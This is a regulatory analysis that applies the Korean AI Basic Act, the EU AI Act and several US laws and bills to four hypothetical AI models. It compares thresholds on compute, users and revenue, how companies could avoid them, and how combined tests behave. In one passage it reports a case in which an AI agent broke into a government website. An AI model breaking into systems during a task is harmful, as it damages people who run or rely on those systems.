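Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly had already introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Under one bill, developers would add machine-readable marks, and service companies would add labels for people. Another would let the government designate individual models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, which would bring Korea closer to the EU's approach.

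### Four invented models

This section compares the Korean Act with five of the American and European texts by applying them all to the same four models. None of the companies has an office in Korea.

- **The lab model** took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its owner uses it only for AI research. Last year the owner earned $200 million, all from an older business that has nothing to do with AI, and spent $2 billion on AI development.
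- **The popular model** took 8 × 10^24 operations. It writes text and makes images for 40 million monthly users, including 4 million in Korea, of whom 30% use it on a typical day.
- **The open-weight model** took 2 × 10^25 operations and writes only text. A company with 30 employees released the weights, and other companies run it as a service.
- **The distilled model** has 800 million parameters. A start-up trained it on 10 trillion tokens to imitate another company's model, which took 4.8 × 10^22 operations. It runs a text chatbot with 2 million monthly users.

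The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 8094 are still bills, so their rows show what would happen if Congress passed them unchanged.

| | Lab model | Popular model | Open-weight model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside while it is only for research; heavier duties if it becomes essential to a service sold in the EU | Ordinary model duties, since it is over 10^23; marks on output; possible designation | Heavier duties, since it is over 10^25; services running it must mark their output | Probably not a general-purpose model, since it is under 10^23; the chatbot must mark its text |
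| California, SB 53 | Lighter duties: over 10^26, but revenue is under $500 million | None: under 10^26 | None: under 10^26 | None: under 10^26 |
| FRONTIER bill | Safety framework and yearly audit: passes the compute, revenue and spending tests | None: under 10^26 | None: under 10^26 | None: under 10^26 |
| H.R. 8094 | None: the owner doesn't offer it to anyone | Disclosures: over 10 million users | Exempt if "fully open-source"; otherwise depends on its users, downloads and risky abilities | None, unless it is good at a risky task |
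| California AI Transparency Act | None: not publicly accessible | Hidden marks on images | No marks, since it writes only text | No marks, since it writes only text |
| South Korea | Probably none: the owner doesn't "provide" it | Notice to users, labels and a representative | Services running it must tell users and label output | Notice to users and labels; a representative if AI revenue reaches 10 billion won |

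SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill cover only the lab model. H.R. 8094, California's transparency law and the Korean Act clearly cover the popular model but probably not the lab model. Only the EU's Act could cover both, depending on what the lab does with its model.

### Results that need explaining

The lab model used the most compute of the four, but in practice SB 53 only requires its owner to report critical incidents, because the owner never releases the model and earns too little to count as a large developer.

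The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER bill is much stricter here. The owner's framework would have to describe how the owner decides whether to use each frontier model internally. A loss of control counts as a critical incident even if nobody gets hurt, and so does theft of the weights. The bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and the owner might argue that its own research isn't commerce. That argument seems weak, since a rule about internal use would make little sense if the bill didn't cover internal models.

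In Korea, the lab model's position depends on the word "provide". At a seminar in November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank provides loans to its customers but uses the AI only internally. It could therefore argue that it is neither kind of AI business and needn't tell applicants about the AI, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang didn't endorse this reading and wants the law clarified to rule it out.

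Shin & Kim use a similar example to make nearly the opposite point. In their summary, a company that develops generative AI and uses it to provide a loan-assessment service is both kinds of business, and has the duties for both generative and high-impact AI. The two examples are consistent if the second company sells its assessments to other lenders, but they conflict if it lends its own money. The lab has a better argument than the bank, because its research doesn't decide anything about a member of the public.

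The results are most lopsided for the open-weight model. Training it cost about $17 million at $1.50 per chip-hour. Under the EU's Act, its developer, which has 30 employees, would have to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is well behind the leading ones. It would have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER bill. The companies that run the model and earn money from it have only labelling duties in Korea and the EU, unless they retrain it heavily.

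H.R. 8094, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, may also not cover the distilled model, because it defines a foundation model as one that "generally" has at least a billion parameters and "generally" uses self-supervision. The start-up's model is smaller than that, and it learned by imitating another model. Even if the model turned out to be good at something dangerous, the start-up could argue that it isn't a foundation model, though the word "generally" leaves the FTC room to disagree.

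### Early warning and exposure

The lab's owner would have known from its chip order that its model would pass 10^26 operations, but the popular model's owner couldn't have known that 40 million people would use it.

Early warning matters most for the open-weight model, since its developer can't recall the weights once they are released. The EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations brings this model under the law before release, but complying is expensive for a small company.

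The popular model exposes far more people to bad advice than the lab model does. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill cover the lab model instead, which makes sense for laws about catastrophes. CSIS found that all the current state bills it compared define catastrophic risk by large numbers of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

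User numbers don't measure everyone's exposure, though. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, 김 reports. The people who run or rely on a website may never have used the agent that attacked it. Australia now plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies, but it hasn't settled which companies the law will cover, and a user threshold would be a poor way to decide.

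### Checking, cost and avoidance

Labeling is the easiest of these duties to check from outside the company. A regulator can open the popular model's app, generate an image and look for the label. Audited revenue is also fairly easy to check, but compute and user totals come from the company's own records.

H.R. 8094 would improve this in one respect, because the information it requires includes the computing power used to train and operate a model. The popular model's owner would have to report its 8 × 10^24 operations because the model has so many users, even though it is far below the bill's compute threshold. The FTC would gradually collect figures for popular models below the threshold, which would help it judge whether 10^26 is still the right number. SB 53 produces no such evidence, and the lab model would go unreported under both.

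The cost of a duty should be compared with the size of the company that bears it. The start-up spent about $40,000 on computing to train its distilled model. Putting "AI-generated" on the chatbot's screen costs very little, so the lack of a size threshold in Korea's labelling rule does the company little harm. But a yearly outside audit could cost more than the model did. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models are hard to justify for a company of that size unless its model is really dangerous.

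*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised both Korea's labels and its compute threshold as blunt, and preferred oversight based on how systems perform. That would suit the popular model, because its mistakes show up in use and its owner can correct it. It would suit the open-weight model less well, because thousands of people could have the file before anyone finds that it performs poorly.

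Each trigger can be avoided in its own way:

- The popular model is 20% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its owner could hold it there and spend more on running it instead, by having it reason for longer before answering.
- H.R. 8094 counts users by model. The owner could divide its 40 million users among five slightly different versions with 8 million each, and argue that none of them passes 10 million. The bill doesn't specify when two versions are the same model. Counting by service, as the EU does for search engines, would prevent this.
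- The lab's owner could escape the FRONTIER bill's heavier duties by moving the research into an independent company with less than $50 million in revenue over three years. Shared ownership would probably defeat this, since the bill adds affiliates' revenue together.
- A company can avoid California's marking rule by sticking to text, which is no use to a company that sells pictures.

The split into five versions would be the cheapest of these and would harm the owner's business least. A good legal test is one that a company can avoid meeting only by giving up something it wants.

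### Which trigger for which harm

A compute threshold is the best available first filter for the risks of help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, as long as a regulator can also designate efficient models that fall below it. Korea's government does not have that power yet, and the pending bill would have to become law before it could regulate a small model that was unusually good at hacking.

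Spending is a better trigger for dangers inside a company, such as stolen weights or careless use of a model for research.

A law aimed at bad advice or political slant should count users and, ideally, the time they spend. A user threshold can be too high, though. The distilled model has two million users, some of them perhaps children, but H.R. 8094 starts at 10 million. A law about children's safety could reasonably start at 1 million, as the Illinois chatbot bill does, or lower.

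Fakes need a rule about output, since one user can deceive a large audience. For loans, jobs and medical treatment, the best trigger is the use itself. Korea's high-impact category covers an AI of any size that rejects loan applicants, unless courts or officials accept the argument about the word "provide".

### Joining tests with "or" and "and"

A law that combines tests with "or" covers any company that meets at least one of them. H.R. 8094 and Korea's rule on representatives work this way. The FRONTIER bill's tiers and Korea's safety duties use "and", so a company has to meet every test.

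Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. One test catches 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Another catches 70% and 20%. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, combining them gives these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered, out of 100 | Harmless models covered, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 80 | 90 |
| Second test alone | 70 | 180 |
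| Either test ("or") | 94 | 252 |
| Both tests ("and") | 56 | 18 |

Using "or" leaves only six dangerous models uncovered, but nearly three-quarters of the models it covers are harmless. Using "and" spares almost all the harmless models but misses 44 dangerous ones. Real tests aren't independent, because companies that spend a lot on AI also tend to train large models, so combining spending with compute changes less than the table suggests. Compute and user numbers are less closely related, as the lab and popular models show, so the choice between "or" and "and" matters more for them. A law that required both 10^26 operations and 10 million users would cover none of the four models. A law that required either one would cover two, if it also applied to internal use.

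The choice between "or" and "and" should depend partly on how burdensome the duty is. Korea's law uses "or" for appointing a representative, which is a light duty, and "and" for running a full safety system, which is a heavy one. H.R. 8094 also uses "or" for a fairly light duty, publishing information. "Or" would be much harder to defend for SB 27's proposed limits on research, because they would burden a harmless company far more if it were covered by mistake. Korea's "and" test is too narrow if no model has ever met all three conditions.

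A law is easier to avoid when it joins its thresholds with "and", because a company needs to stay below only one, and it will pick the one that costs least to stay below. The lab's owner can't cheaply shrink a model it has already trained, but it could delay some sales to stay below a revenue threshold. If the law used "or", the owner would have to stay below every threshold.

However, joining tests with "and" makes it easier for a company to find out that it isn't covered. The start-up with the distilled model can see that it used far less than 10^26 operations, so it doesn't have to work out whether its technology is "state-of-the-art" or its possible effects are "broad and serious". Under H.R. 8094 it would also have to consider the danger test, which might cover it even if its compute, users and downloads don't. Vague tests therefore do less harm when a law joins them with "and" to a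 number that most companies can easily see they haven't reached.
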